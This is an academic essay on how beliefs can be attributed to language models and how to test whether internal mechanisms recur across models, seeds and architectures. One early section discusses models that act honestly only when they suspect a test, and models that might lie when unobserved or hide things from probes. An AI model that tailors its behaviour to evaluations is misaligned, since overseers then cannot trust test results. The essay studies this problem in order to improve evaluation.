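If a belief is a pattern in behaviour, attributing one to an AI requires saying whose behaviour counts. The candidates include the weights, a persona the model adopts, and an instance (the weights together with the text of one conversation). Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the underlying language model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot built on it.

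Smolin and Wilder made the choice between weights and instance partly measurable. In Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, they found that about half the variation in stated probabilities depended on the preceding piece of reasoning. In a second experiment with the same two models, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin, but the predictions usually kept some accuracy across different pieces.

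Instances of a model tend to start with similar beliefs, which then diverge as the instances reason. A developer who wants to predict what a model will assume across many future conversations needs to know which beliefs its instances share, while someone monitoring an agent halfway through a task needs to know what that instance has come to believe.

### Where the pattern may break

Many interpretability researchers would reply that the most important cases are those where past behaviour is a poor guide. Suppose a model answers honestly whenever it suspects a test. Its record is equally consistent with wanting to tell the truth and with wanting to pass tests. Friedman and Duede ask for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. A test that the model can recognise is not severe, because a model that only wanted to pass tests would pass it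 too.

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) treats this as a basic difficulty for behavioural evaluation, and includes scenarios meant to reveal whether a model detects a test and adjusts its behaviour. But a model that understood the purpose of those scenarios could adjust to them too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that language models also readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so their behaviour in an invented scenario may show only what the role requires.

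Evaluators can try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute collected records of its staff using the coding agent Claude Code, and measured how well models could tell these records from tests when asked. The institute also searched test transcripts for signs that a model had raised the possibility of a test unprompted. Suspicion need not invalidate the results if real tasks make the model suspicious just as often, because it would then be equally guarded in ordinary use. Making tests realistic helps with common tasks, but much less with rare opportunities that no evaluator has thought to simulate.

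New situations are a problem even if the model isn't being strategic. Dennett remarks that predicting an alarm clock full of liquid helium requires going back to physics, because knowing what the clock is for no longer helps. Similarly, a formula that works for kidney disease and Werewolf may fail for an agent that has new tools or has been working alone for weeks. Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. They regard slow, cautious progress as a virtue of their approach, but developers want a law mainly for conditions that nobody has tested.

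None of this refutes interpretationism as an account of what belief is. *AI Wellbeing* explains that interpretationists look at how a system is disposed to act, including in situations it has never met. A model that would lie when unobserved already has that disposition, and the best interpretation of the model would include it. Dennett grants that predictions from the physical stance are more accurate than those from the intentional stance, though usually far too laborious. Activations could therefore provide evidence about dispositions that a model has not yet shown in its behaviour.

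But that evidence depends on behaviour or known facts in other cases. A researcher might check a probe against thousands of ordinary answers, then use it to read a model that may be hiding something. The reading is informative only if the mechanism behind it works the same way in both situations. Using the probe on the next model also requires the two models to share that mechanism, or at least the part the probe reads.

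## How to test whether two models contain the same mechanism

Two separately trained models never have identical weights, so any claim that they share a mechanism depends on which differences the researcher ignores. The criterion can be so strict that two models with the same design but different random seeds have nothing in common, or so loose that a trained network matches random noise.

### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

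A researcher describing only GPT-2 can list a circuit's attention heads by layer and number. As Trott points out, the list is no use for other models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

To generalise, researchers need a sample that represents the population. Cognitive scientists have often lacked one because they mostly studied English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Language models are even harder to sample, because no one has defined their population and existing models reflect the research and commercial interests of their developers. Testing more models from one family doesn't help much, because they could all share a mechanism that other families lack, just as every sample of jade in Kim's example could be jadeite.

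Neurophysiologists also have to compare brains that differ in detail, and they classify cells by such things as gene expression, timing and connections. Trott adapts this idea and proposes five axes along which mechanisms in different models might correspond:

| Axis | What has to match | Trott's evidence on previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the component does | Attention pattern only |
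| Positional | Its place in the network, either absolute (layer 3) or relative (halfway up) | Weak agreement |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | Close agreement |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | None |
| Configurational | The region it occupies in the space of weights or activations | None |

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits *must* agree to count as doing the same thing. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case that they are the same mechanism, and disagreement can show how the models differ.

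His study of previous-token heads in the Pythia models shows that the axes can come apart. He ran ten short English stories through every model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For a sentence of n tokens, he scored each head by

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j. He then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

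The heads emerged at about the same stage in all the models, though slightly earlier in larger ones, where the scores also rose more steeply and peaked higher. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These figures are a little less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate fairly well. The heads' locations were less regular. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across sizes there was only a slight tendency towards the middle layers.

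Trott selected the attention heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore supports a generalisation about when a certain attention pattern appears in one family of models trained on the same data. A law about belief would need, above all, evidence about what a mechanism does in the model.

### Matching features one at a time

Suppose researchers have trained an SAE on each of two models and want to know which features recur. They can run the same text through both models and record how strongly each feature responds to each token. If fₜ and gₜ are two features' responses to token t, and f̄ and ḡ are their averages, the correlation between them is

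r = Σ(fₜ − f̄)(gₜ − ḡ) / √[Σ(fₜ − f̄)² · Σ(gₜ − ḡ)²].

The researchers then pair each feature with the one in the other model that correlates with it most.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used this method on several pairs of models that split text into the same tokens. They discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to things like spaces and punctuation, feature pairs with no top keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the feature pairs, so their similarity scores describe only the best-matched features, not the whole dictionary. Correlated features may also represent different things, as in Olah and colleagues' example of fur and dogs' bodies.

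Researchers can also compare the features' directions. An SAE's encoder measures how strongly each feature is present. Its decoder has a direction for each feature and adds these directions up to rebuild the activation. The cosine similarity of two decoder directions u and v is u · v / (|u||v|). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

This comparison makes sense only if the models use the same coordinates. Imagine two models whose activations contain just two numbers. Both represent whether a sentence mentions a capital city and whether it is a question. Model A represents "capital" along (1, 0) and "question" along (0, 1), while model B represents "capital" along (0, 1) and "question" along (−1, 0). The cosine similarity of the two "capital" directions is

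(1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0,

which suggests that the features are unrelated. But a quarter turn, which sends every point (x, y) to (−y, x), carries all of A's activations onto B's. It moves A's "capital" direction to (0, 1), and the cosine similarity becomes 1. A probe trained to read "capital" from the first number in A would give nonsense in B, where the first number tracks questions, with the sign reversed.

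Researchers can avoid the matching step by training one dictionary on both models' activations. Each feature in the dictionary can have a different direction in each model. In the example, a "capital" feature would have the direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. Lan and colleagues mention two such designs, crosscoders and universal SAEs. These methods are designed to find shared features, so researchers still need separate evidence that both models use a feature in the same way.

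### Finding the rotation

With real models, researchers have to estimate the rotation from data. They run the same inputs through both models and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation R (reflections are usually allowed too) that makes

‖XR − Y‖

as small as possible, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can change the coordinates without changing the geometry. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that the method needs paired examples and the same number of dimensions in both models, and can only capture a linear relationship.

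The size of the error that remains after alignment can overstate its practical effect. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned models that had learned different languages separately. At layer 8, the error was 79% to 93% as large as the activations, but most of it lay in directions along which the activations hardly vary, and it had little practical effect.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows why two models' activations need to be aligned before testing whether the same features recur in both. McCann trained an SAE on one of nine seeds of Pythia-70m and used it to reconstruct the activations of the other eight. Explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation, was negative through most of the network. After a Procrustes rotation, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99. Without the rotation,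 someone might have concluded that the models had no features in common.

McCann also argues that the rotation between two seeds is effectively random. In d dimensions, a random rotation should differ from no rotation by about √(2d), measured in the same way as the Procrustes error. For Pythia-70m, which has 512 dimensions, the expected value is 32.00, and the study's average was 31.99. A finer statistical comparison also found no difference from random rotations.

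However, the decoder directions of McCann's separately trained SAEs already matched before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, even the best match among the roughly 4,000 features should usually be below 0.2. McCann does not explain the discrepancy. It might be an artefact of the SAE setup, for instance if all the SAEs started from the same directions and many of these hardly moved in training. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests for a random rotation more directly, by checking whether two Pythia seeds match better on their own axes than on randomly rotated ones.

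The restored reconstruction is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a much smaller model that McCann trained to track nested brackets, an SAE reconstructed random noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as real activations. A better test is whether the same SAE feature responds to the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two models was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Rotation greatly improved the match, but much of the features' behaviour still differed.

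A shared geometry does not guarantee a shared circuit. McCann aligned the bracket models as closely as possible, then used the effect of removing each component from one model to predict the effect of removing its counterpart from another. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.52 to 0.69.

In a post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann invites scrutiny of the claim about random rotations and lists a test on models with at least ten billion parameters as still open. Until someone replicates the result at that scale, it is best treated as a methodological warning that a low cosine similarity between two models' truth directions is not evidence that the models represent truth differently.

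### Comparing whole layers

Some measures ignore rotation altogether. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of one model's activation numbers and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers usually average the correlations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether the two models treat the same inputs as similar to one another. Its simplest version is

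CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

after subtracting each column's average from X and Y. For the two-dimensional models above, both measures give a perfect score of 1 without any rotation. CCA would still give 1 if model B also stretched one of its axes, but CKA would not.

A similarity score for a whole layer may reveal little about one feature. CKA depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most. If a truth direction accounted for little of the variation, two models could score highly even if only one of them had it.

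### Ruling out chance and untrained structure

Any method that fits an alignment can fit chance patterns in the data. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles, so researchers should fit it on some inputs and test it on others. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of how learning two languages affects a model's representations, tested every alignment on concepts that had not been used to fit it. The difference it found between models remained under a more flexible alignment, which suggests that the choice of alignment had not created the difference. McCann does not describe a held-out test of this kind for the Pythia rotations.

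Two unrelated sets of activations can also get high scores. If researchers compare two models on 100 sentences, using 500 activation numbers per sentence from each model, CCA can almost always find weighted sums that agree perfectly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA scores expected by chance also rise with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs.

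Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing. The researcher keeps X as it is and reorders the rows of Y, so that one model's activation for "Paris is the capital of France" is compared with the other's for some unrelated sentence. Repeating this 200 times shows what scores chance produces. If τ is the level that only about 5% of them exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. With an (invented) raw score of 0.60 and a τ of 0.40, the corrected score is 0.33. If the researcher searched many pairs of layers and reported the best, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search, because the best of many chance scores will be higher than a typical one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adopts the same procedure.

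The correction can change a study's conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on captioned images. Raw CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correction reduced that correlation to 0.45. Another measure, the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, kept a correlation of about 0.85. More capable language models were therefore more similar to the vision models in which inputs they placed close together, but there was little evidence that the models' overall geometry was converging.

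The chance level can vary between groups of features even within one comparison. Lan and colleagues compared a layer of Pythia-70m with a layer of Pythia-160m. For 228 features related to time, the CCA-based score was 0.59, against 0.05 when shuffled. For 24 features related to emotions, it was 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled. Both scores are well above chance, but the chance level is higher for the smaller group.

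Shuffling can't rule out a match that comes from the text itself or from the models' architecture. Researchers need networks with random weights to do that. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge which tokens would activate the feature. In many settings this worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Random networks apparently preserve enough of their input's structure to yield features that look meaningful. But most of the random copies' features responded to only one or a few tokens, whereas features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

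Probes need the same control. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes of the residual stream were 94% accurate in a trained Pythia-1B and 84% in a randomly initialised one. If a researcher found 94% accuracy in two trained models, the result would have recurred, but much of that accuracy would be possible without training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It recommends random networks as a routine control, along with less drastic controls such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained model. It also warns that some causal methods can find explanations in random networks, so interventions need controls as much as probes do.

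### Using one model's state in another

None of these measures shows whether a shared state has the same function in both models. Model stitching tests this by connecting the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Researchers train a map T that turns the first model's activation h₁ into one the second can use, then feed T(h₁) into the second model's remaining layers. If the combined model performs well, its two parts are compatible in at least that sense. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), networks trained on the same task under different settings can usually be stitched together with little loss in performance, and some researchers took this as evidence that all successful networks learn similar representations.

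Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) undermine that inference in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) explains how this can happen. The map T only has to produce one activation that triggers each correct answer. It can also draw on information that the first model carries but never uses.

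Grant's alternative is to swap only the part of the activation that matters, in both directions. For each model he fits a rotation, Q₁ or Q₂, that moves the relevant information into the same few coordinates. If D keeps those coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I leaves everything unchanged, the second model's new activation is

h₂′ = Q₂⁻¹[(I − D)Q₂h₂ + DQ₁h₁].

The researcher rotates both activations, replaces the relevant coordinates of the second with those of the first, and rotates the result back. Grant trained small networks to read a series of objects and then produce the same number of responses. Suppose the first network has counted three objects and the second has counted five. If they store the count in the same way, the second should give three responses after the swap, and the first should give five after the reverse swap. Grant scores each comparison by whichever direction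 works worse.

Swaps worked well between recurrent networks with different seeds but poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer, even though the hidden states of the latter two were fairly similar by CKA. The recurrent network carries a running count, while the transformer recomputes the count from the earlier tokens at each step, so replacing the transformer's current state doesn't replace the information it will use next. The CKA score reflected the information present in both networks but not the difference in how they used it.

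Most of Grant's networks are tiny, but he also fine-tuned toxic and non-toxic versions of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and applied the method to them. Swaps between toxic versions worked better than swaps between toxic and non-toxic ones.

Steering vectors offer a simpler test of transfer. McCann built three in one Pythia-70m model, including one for sentiment, and added them unchanged to models trained with other random seeds. They changed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would make them transfer properly, but did not test this.

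A similar test for belief could use a sentence that both models normally treat as true, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Model B reads this sentence while model A reads "Rome is the capital of France". A researcher then replaces B's position on its truth direction with A's, using a rotation fitted on other sentences. If the direction has the same function in both models, B should plan a visit to the French government somewhere other than Paris, and the reverse swap should make A treat Rome as the capital. A swap of equal size along a random direction should have neither effect. These results would be good evidence that the models use the state in the same way, but not that the same circuit produces it.

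## How much recurs across seeds, sizes and architectures

A law about a class of models needs evidence from more than one of them. Most circuit research can't provide that evidence because a typical study examines one model, often at one point in its training, as Biderman and colleagues point out in *Position*. Studies that compare models report anything from very little recurrence to a great deal, depending on what they vary and what they count as a match.

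### Neurons and induction heads

In 2015 Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared neurons in networks that had the same design but different seeds. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites their work as evidence of convergent learning, the tendency of such networks to develop functionally similar features. In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues found "universal neurons" in GPT-2, which respond to the same inputs at similar depths in separately trained copies of the model. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to compare, so most later studies have compared SAE features or circuits instead.

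The best-known recurring circuit copies text. Suppose a passage mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats the word "Ada". A previous-token head has already recorded, at "Lovelace", that the preceding token was "Ada". An induction head attends to the position with that record and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues described this circuit in 2022. It occurs in many transformers and forms abruptly early in training.

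Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed two other circuits through training and across Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), they found that the algorithm stayed stable while its individual components fluctuated.

### One algorithm for clock arithmetic or two

A dispute about clock arithmetic shows how much can depend on the unit of comparison. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks trained on the same sums could learn two unrelated algorithms, which they called the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the numbers a and b on a circle, at angles θ and φ. The Clock adds the angles, which gives another point on the circle. The Pizza adds the two points as vectors:

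(cos θ + cos φ, sin θ + sin φ) = 2cos((θ − φ)/2) · (cos((θ + φ)/2), sin((θ + φ)/2)).

The second factor depends only on a + b, the sum the network has to compute. The first depends on a − b and is zero when the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the Pizza's results fill a disc instead of tracing a circle. If some networks used one algorithm and some the other, this would be a counterexample to the universality hypothesis on one of the simplest tasks available.

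Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the counterexample. They grouped all the neurons that work at the same frequency and looked at the shape of the group's activity, instead of interpreting neurons one by one. In one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks, they found the Pizza's disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation.

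They explain this with a simple model of a neuron in the first layer, whose input is roughly

cos(θ + α) + cos(φ + β),

where α and β are fixed shifts that the network learns. If α and β are equal in every neuron of the group, the group's activity forms a disc. If they vary independently, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's circle can't arise in either case. Across hundreds of trained networks, the designs that supposedly produced Clocks and Pizzas had almost the same distribution of shifts. Only a design that kept the two inputs separate at first produced a torus.

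A linear map flattens the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both shapes as members of one family. This removes the counterexample, but partly because their criterion is broad. Someone who required the same geometry would still count two kinds of network. The reanalysis doesn't affect Chughtai and colleagues' finding, since networks trained from different seeds can still use different frequencies.

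### How much of the difference comes from the SAE

Researchers who compare the features of two language models usually compare two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with its own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's seed. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

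Only 42% of features were shared across seeds in SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the Pythia features appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the closest feature available to match with it in another SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

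These SAEs take the same activations as input, so the language model can't have caused the differences. The result also depends heavily on the choice of SAE. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 features five times and matched 93.3% of the features on average. *Aligned Training* (2026) raised the similarity between seeds by changing how the SAE learns.

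*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. It counts how often each feature had a close match in the other SAEs, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%.

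Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a number the researchers chose to allow for the unstable features' lower frequency. Automated descriptions of unstable features tended to mention word fragments, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles.

However, the unstable features together occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can describe such a region in several equally good ways, and that its seed determines which one it finds. They tested this by generating artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows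 that instability can arise in this way, but not that every unstable feature in GPT-2 does.

As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automated descriptions could still score well, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment. Recurrence across SAE seeds is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a plausible description.

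In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide a way to compare the SAE's contribution with the model's. For each SAE feature in Pythia-160M, they looked for the feature elsewhere whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

| Where they looked for a match | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs trained on another seed of Pythia | 0.725 |
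| SAEs trained on Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture | 0.681 |

Random SAEs almost always averaged below 0.2. The correlation with Mamba is 0.319 short of perfect, and 0.194 of that gap appears even when the language model stays the same. Correlations can't be divided exactly into causes, but this suggests that the SAEs account for more than half of the apparent difference between the models. If researchers find a feature for deception in one model's SAE but not in its successor's, they should retrain the SAE several times before concluding that the successor lacks it. This matters most for rare or context-specific features, which vary the most between seeds, according to Barez and colleagues.

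### Attention heads with different seeds

Attention heads avoid this problem because they are parts of the model itself. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style transformers, using 50 seeds per configuration for models with two, four or eight layers and five for those with twelve. They ran the same 100 prompts through every model and recorded which tokens each head attended to. They measured a head's stability as its average cosine similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer of every other model.

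In one eight-layer design, average head stability was close to 1 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Across designs, heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Longer prompts also reduced stability. How much recurs can depend on training choices that barely affect performance. For example, training with AdamW, an optimiser that limits the growth of the weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models.

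Some of the dip may come from the matching method. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more closely, so each has several possible matches in another model. A distinctive head in the middle layers has fewer. They also tested each head's importance by removing it. In the later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more, although the correlations were small and noisy.

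Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the attention heads that write to it. But they measured the stream with CKA, which ignores rotations, and compared heads by their attention patterns, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. It is plausible that the stream is more stable, since the outputs of different sets of heads can add up to similar totals. This gives some reason to look for a belief state in the residual stream before looking in a particular head.

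### One copying task and 75 circuits

Even a single model can appear to use several circuits for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with a simple copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model had to give the target word next, as an induction circuit would.

The researchers used four sets of words, from rare to common, and a fifth that mixed them according to their frequency in the training data. They ran an automated search three times for each set. The search removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those whose removal would change the output too much. The searches produced 75 circuits.

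| Model | Accuracy recovered by connections found for all five word sets, as a share of the full circuit's | Overlap between circuits for different word sets | Benefit of set-specific connections on other sets, relative to their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 71% | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 67% | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 53% | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 45% | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 14% | 0.37 | 97% |

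The overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Each figure compares circuits within a single model, so the fall from 71% to 14% does not measure how much large and small models have in common.

The last column is evidence that larger models do not use different mechanisms for rare and common words, despite the fall. Connections that the search found for only one word set helped almost as much with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. When the researchers replaced the activations for one word set with those for another in these models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

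Repeating the search produced different circuits too. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections for a given word set appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that large models have several routes for the same information, and that small differences in the prompts determine which route the search keeps. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. The same analysis detected the difference in six such models, so it can identify separate mechanisms when they exist.

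If two models' circuits share few connections, that is therefore only weak evidence that the models work differently. Researchers can also overestimate how similar models are, because many studies test a circuit by keeping every output of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, this lenient test raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points. A circuit that seems to recur and work in several models may owe much of its success to connections outside it.

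The general copying mechanism was much more consistent than the list of connections. In all four models above 70 million parameters, heads with the induction pattern were concentrated in the core that all five word sets shared. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 such heads were in that core.

### From transformers to Mamba

Mamba uses a running state, which it updates at each token, and a small filter that mixes a few neighbouring tokens, instead of attention heads. Wang and colleagues found that it still performs induction in much the same way as a transformer. In the Ada Lovelace example, the filter combines "Ada" and "Lovelace", and the model stores the pair in its running state, then retrieves "Lovelace" at the second "Ada". It stores the pair one token late, after "Lovelace", and the researchers don't know why. Most of this happened in layer 17 of 24.

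The two models also developed similar features at similar relative depths. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and the best match for a Pythia feature was usually in the Mamba layer with about twice its layer number. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched Mamba about as well as they matched another seed of Pythia. Both models learned from the same dataset, however, so the study can't show how much would recur with different training data.

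*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two independently developed coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as a loop or an import statement, Wilam wrote prompts that used the concept in different ways. The neurons active in all of these prompts formed set A. Set B came from prompts that used the same keyword outside its normal role, for example inside a comment. The share of A that was not in B measured how much circuitry was specific to the concept rather than to the word.

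The same concepts tended to have the most dedicated circuitry in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But this circuitry peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both languages. For six simple Python keywords, Qwen's circuits grew sharply in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's stayed almost empty until layer 10. Wilam used the same fixed activation threshold to count active neurons in every layer of both models, so differences in activation scale may explain some of these contrasts.

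Vision models provide similar evidence. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained a shared set of features on pairs of large image classifiers. For a typical pair, a few hundred features that appeared in both models' circuits gave 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in each model. Hundreds more shared features mattered in only one model's circuit. Two models can therefore represent the same property while only one uses it to produce a given answer. This is a serious problem for a law that infers a belief from the presence of a representation.

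### Whether better models become more alike

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the most ambitious claim about recurrence. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the representations converge towards.

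The correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues introduced weakened the trend in CKA but not the trend in neighbour overlap. One reason is that neighbour overlap has a low chance level. For unrelated models, the expected overlap between each input's k nearest neighbours, among n inputs, is

k/(n − 1).

With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, this is about 1%, however large the models are.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs they represent as near each other but not on the distances between them. Two models might both place "Paris is the capital of France" next to "Madrid is the capital of Spain" but disagree about how close the two sentences are compared with other pairs.

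The stronger hypothesis may still be true. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers compare many layers and report only the best score, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that settling it requires first stating which differences between representations to ignore. Under a very permissive standard, almost any two models match on a small sample. A strict standard requires the distances between representations to be the same in both models, which can't be expected when their designs differ. Models might also agree on one set of inputs and differ on another.

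*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence between models. A more modest reading is that models converge on the statistics of whatever produced their data. For language models, those statistics include people's mistakes, so two models could agree closely because they had learned the same misconception. Sentences that a model represents similarly can also differ in truth value. For example, a model could place a sentence close to its negation because both concern the same subject, while treating one as true and the other as false.

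### Whether content recurs more than mechanism

Wilam concludes that universality lies in what models represent rather than where or how they process it. Many of the other results fit this pattern. Residual streams recurred more than attention heads, and Riechers and colleagues found the same belief-state geometry in networks that must compute it by different steps.

But location can recur too, since features in Pythia and Mamba had similar relative depths. The induction algorithm recurred in both architectures, even though they implement it with different parts. However, the content of individual SAE features often failed to recur between two analyses of the same model.

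Differences in the level of detail explain these results at least as well. "Store each token with the one before it, then look up what followed" describes induction in both transformers and Mamba, but a second search of the same model may not reproduce a list of the exact connections involved. Wilam's evidence about content was fairly coarse, since two models can rank concepts similarly without representing any of them in the same way. These studies did not compare content and mechanism at the same level of detail, as a fair test would.

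This favours defining M in the candidate law by a general algorithm or a region of the residual stream, rather than by a single SAE feature or a list of connections. But the evidence of recurrence comes mostly from studies of copying, arithmetic, programming keywords and image recognition. None of these studies tested whether a state that represents a proposition as true, or as a goal, recurs with the same role.

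Such states may be harder to match. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the features with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple ones, such as punctuation marks, prefixes and single words. Features with more abstract themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. A pair of features with a score in that range might represent the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples, or they might represent different things, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

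## Whether behaviour fixes a single internal account

If models with the same outputs had to have the same representations, a developer who found a state in one model could tell from outputs alone that another model had it too. A law about belief would also be better supported if the evidence about a single model fit only one explanation of how it works. Both conditions concern identifiability, a term from statistics. Something is identifiable if the permitted evidence allows only one answer, apart from stated differences such as the choice of coordinates.

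### What equal outputs guarantee

The theory covers models that compute their outputs in a particular way. The model turns an input x into a list of M numbers f(x), called an embedding. For every possible output y it also has a list of M numbers g(y), called an unembedding. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. A language model has this form if x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and f(x) is the last-layer activation from which the model computes its probabilities. Many image classifiers have it too, with labels in place of tokens.

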